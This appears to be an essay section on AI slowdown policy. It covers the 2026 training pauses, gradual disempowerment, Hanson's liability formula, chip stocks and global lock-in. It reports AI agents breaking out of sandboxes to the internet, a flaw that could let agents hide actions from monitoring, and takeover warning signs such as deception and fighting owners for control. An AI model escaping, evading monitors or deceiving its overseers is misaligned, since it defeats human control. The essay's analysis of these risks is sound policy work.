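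Amodei said in his November essay that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.

| Developer and period | What it held back | What continued |
|---|---|---|
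| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models, and its largest planned run for longer | Smaller training runs, other research and public products |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Public use of its existing products |
| OpenAI, from late September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Development of later models |
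| Anthropic, November to at least January | Pretraining of its next flagship model | Smaller experiments and public products |

The companies mostly held back training, testing and internal use, while the public kept using AI. One exception came before most of these pauses, when Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, as Fortune reported in July. That suspension shows that a government can stop public use of a model, but it was not meant to slow the spread of AI through society.

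OpenAI's September pause is the best evidence that a short delay can reduce the risk from a single system. The company had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before it resumed training. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found further weaknesses in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected the safeguards on its public products, but the evaluators had not verified this.

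Anthropic is also using its delay for safety work. It has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees are following. This changes the balance between the two kinds of work, which a pause alone would not do.

The delay is still small compared with the speed of progress. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping. At double speed, even if Anthropic stopped all work for six weeks, it would make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as in 92 weeks at the old pace.

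Outsiders also can't check the delay. The blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. It argues that Anthropic did postpone something, because the company had already mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic decides for itself when the safety work is good enough, and it released two new models on 9 November.

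Mowshowitz raises a more basic objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argues that Anthropic races towards superintelligence partly to set an example of responsible practice, and that this pushes its competitors to race too. If he is right, a six-week delay offsets only a little of the speed that the company itself has added.

### Measures against gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues propose remedies that directly address people's loss of influence, starting with ways to measure it. Besides AI's share of major business decisions, researchers could track its share of national output and of the content people watch and read. They could also measure how complicated laws have become, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them. A related measure, the Remote Labor Index, tests whether AI agents can complete real freelance projects in fields such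 as architecture and video production. In late 2025 the best agent could fully automate only 2.5 per cent of them. Newer models may do much better, and the index does not measure how much influence people have kept.

Governments could also limit AI's role, for example by requiring a person to approve critical decisions or by barring AI systems from owning property. But such rules can easily become a formality. An official who spends 30 seconds on each case can approve 960 decisions in an eight-hour day without understanding any of them. To have real influence, the official needs enough time to disagree and the power to stop the decision.

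Another proposal is to tax income from AI and use the money to keep people working in important sectors. Suppose an accountant costs a firm $60,000 a year and an equally good AI costs $20,000. A subsidy of $40,000 makes them equally expensive. If the price of the AI falls to $1,000, the subsidy has to rise to $59,000, and the government is paying almost the whole salary. The accountant still has a job but now depends on the state, which is the weakness Kulveit and colleagues see in redistribution. Reserving military and police jobs for humans could protect people better, because soldiers and police officers can refuse an order.

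Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that restrict AI could fall behind those that don't. A slower pace would reduce these pressures somewhat but not remove them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" also proposes strengthening people's influence, for instance with faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that argue for an individual's interests. Giving voters more power might not be enough, because AI could also have changed what they want. For the longer term, the paper calls for research into how a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems can keep serving human interests. According to the paper, nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment, so a slowdown would mainly provide time to look for one.

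### Hanson's liability proposal

Hanson thinks foom is unlikely, but he wants a policy that would help if he is wrong and do little harm if he is right. In *Foom Liability*, he proposes making developers pay for accidents that resemble the early stages of a takeover. He expects many of these near misses for every full takeover, so developers who try to prevent near misses should also make a full takeover less likely.

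The owner of an AI system would have to pay for the harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Courts already treat dynamite and pet tigers this way, because it is hard to judge how much care is enough. The damages would be D = (M + H) × F^N, where H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that lawmakers choose. N counts how many of eight warning signs helped to cause the harm:

- the AI improved itself
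- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people on purpose
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $10 million, F is 2 and an accident causes $5 million of harm. The owner pays $15 million if none of the warning signs contributed, $120 million if three did and $3.84 billion if all eight did. Hanson would also require developers to have insurance, since some couldn't afford such a bill. If a developer has a 1 per cent chance each year of an accident with all eight signs, its insurer would need to charge at least $38 million a year. Halving the risk would save the developer about $19 million a year, giving it a financial reason to be careful before any accident happens.

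Another post called *Foom Liability*, on the forum LessWrong, supports the idea, with insurance for $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban. Its author at first thought the rule would amount to a near-total ban on very advanced AI, but came to value the incentive for insurers to study the risks carefully. LawAI, a legal research organisation, has similarly proposed punitive damages when a small accident could easily have become a catastrophe too large to insure.

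The proposal depends on near misses being more common than takeovers. A system that waited until it was almost certain to win might cause no accidents beforehand, and after a successful takeover nobody could sue. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about such policies, said he could imagine this one helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

Liability would do very little to prevent gradual disempowerment. A company that replaces its staff with AI usually breaks no law, and a court couldn't easily tell which of a million such decisions had caused people to lose their influence. Few of Hanson's warning signs would be present either.

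### Chips, rivals and delayed benefits

A pause in training could make a later takeover faster if chips kept accumulating. Suppose the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and developers stop training for two years. When they start again, they have four times as many chips and can run four times as many automated researchers. In the earlier example with r = 2, the ten doublings would then take a little over three months instead of 13.

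Governments could reduce this risk by also limiting chip production, or by letting developers resume gradually, as OpenAI's proposed levels would require. The pauses of 2026 were too short for the problem to matter much, because at the same rate of growth the stock of chips increases by only about 8 per cent in six weeks.

Competitors could also catch up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in a six-week pause.

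Competitors may also slow down when the leader does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. For example, they train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that American companies have proven. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it.

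A limit on American computing power would be riskier. ChinaTalk expects it to shrink the American lead over China but probably not eliminate it, because each step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last. If a step takes ten times as much, a developer that gives up half its computing power falls back by only about 0.3 of a step. China is also short of chips. The United States may therefore not need an agreement with China in order to regulate, although the estimate would be less reassuring if Chinese developers could get many more chips or steal unreleased models.

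Slowing down also delays the benefits of AI. Suppose a future system would save a million lives a year through better medicine. A six-week delay would mean about 115,000 more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 70,000. A ten-year delay would mean 10 million more deaths and would need to reduce the chance by more than 1 in 800. Hanson told Grace that delay was unlikely to make a difference in the long run.

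Regulation can also protect the companies that help to write it. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that suit it. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public. The danger still matters because a slowdown that drove out smaller developers would leave fewer organisations in control of the most powerful systems.

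### Global control and lock-in

A long slowdown would probably need worldwide enforcement, since any country that ignored it could take the lead. Hanson fears such enforcement more than he fears AI. He told Grace that humanity might become so afraid of change that governments would coordinate globally to prevent it. Nobody would then settle other star systems, because distant colonies would be beyond anyone's control, and civilisation would slowly decay. He compares this to people's turn away from nuclear energy, which he thinks could have given them ten times as much energy.

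Such an authority could cause lock-in even if its founders had good intentions. To enforce a ban, it would need to inspect data centres everywhere and overrule any government that resisted. No independent country would be left to try a different policy and show that it worked better. This would be worse under Hanson's later theory of cultural drift, in which harmful customs disappear only if healthier cultures exist to replace them.

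Aaronson shares some of this concern. When he and Hanson discussed a world that had banned thinking machines, Aaronson said it would be hard to separate the effects of the ban from those of the totalitarian regime needed to enforce it. Mowshowitz broadly agreed with Hanson about the dangers of global government but was willing to accept them, because he thinks the alternative could destroy everything good about the universe. Lantz notices that Hanson and his opponents both fear that civilisation could drift into a dead end and get stuck there.

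Some ways of slowing down would not require a world government. Amodei proposes national laws that take effect once AI reaches certain levels of capability, and Hanson's liability rule would let developers continue as long as they could insure the risk. A few countries that make or own most of the advanced chips could also agree on limits without governing anyone else. These measures would be easier to reverse than a world government, though they could also be evaded more easily.

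An international agreement could end automatically after, say, five years unless its members renewed it. Governments could then let it lapse if the danger turned out to be small or the authority enforcing it abused its power. But an authority strong enough to shut down any data centre in the world might also be able to stop its members from leaving.
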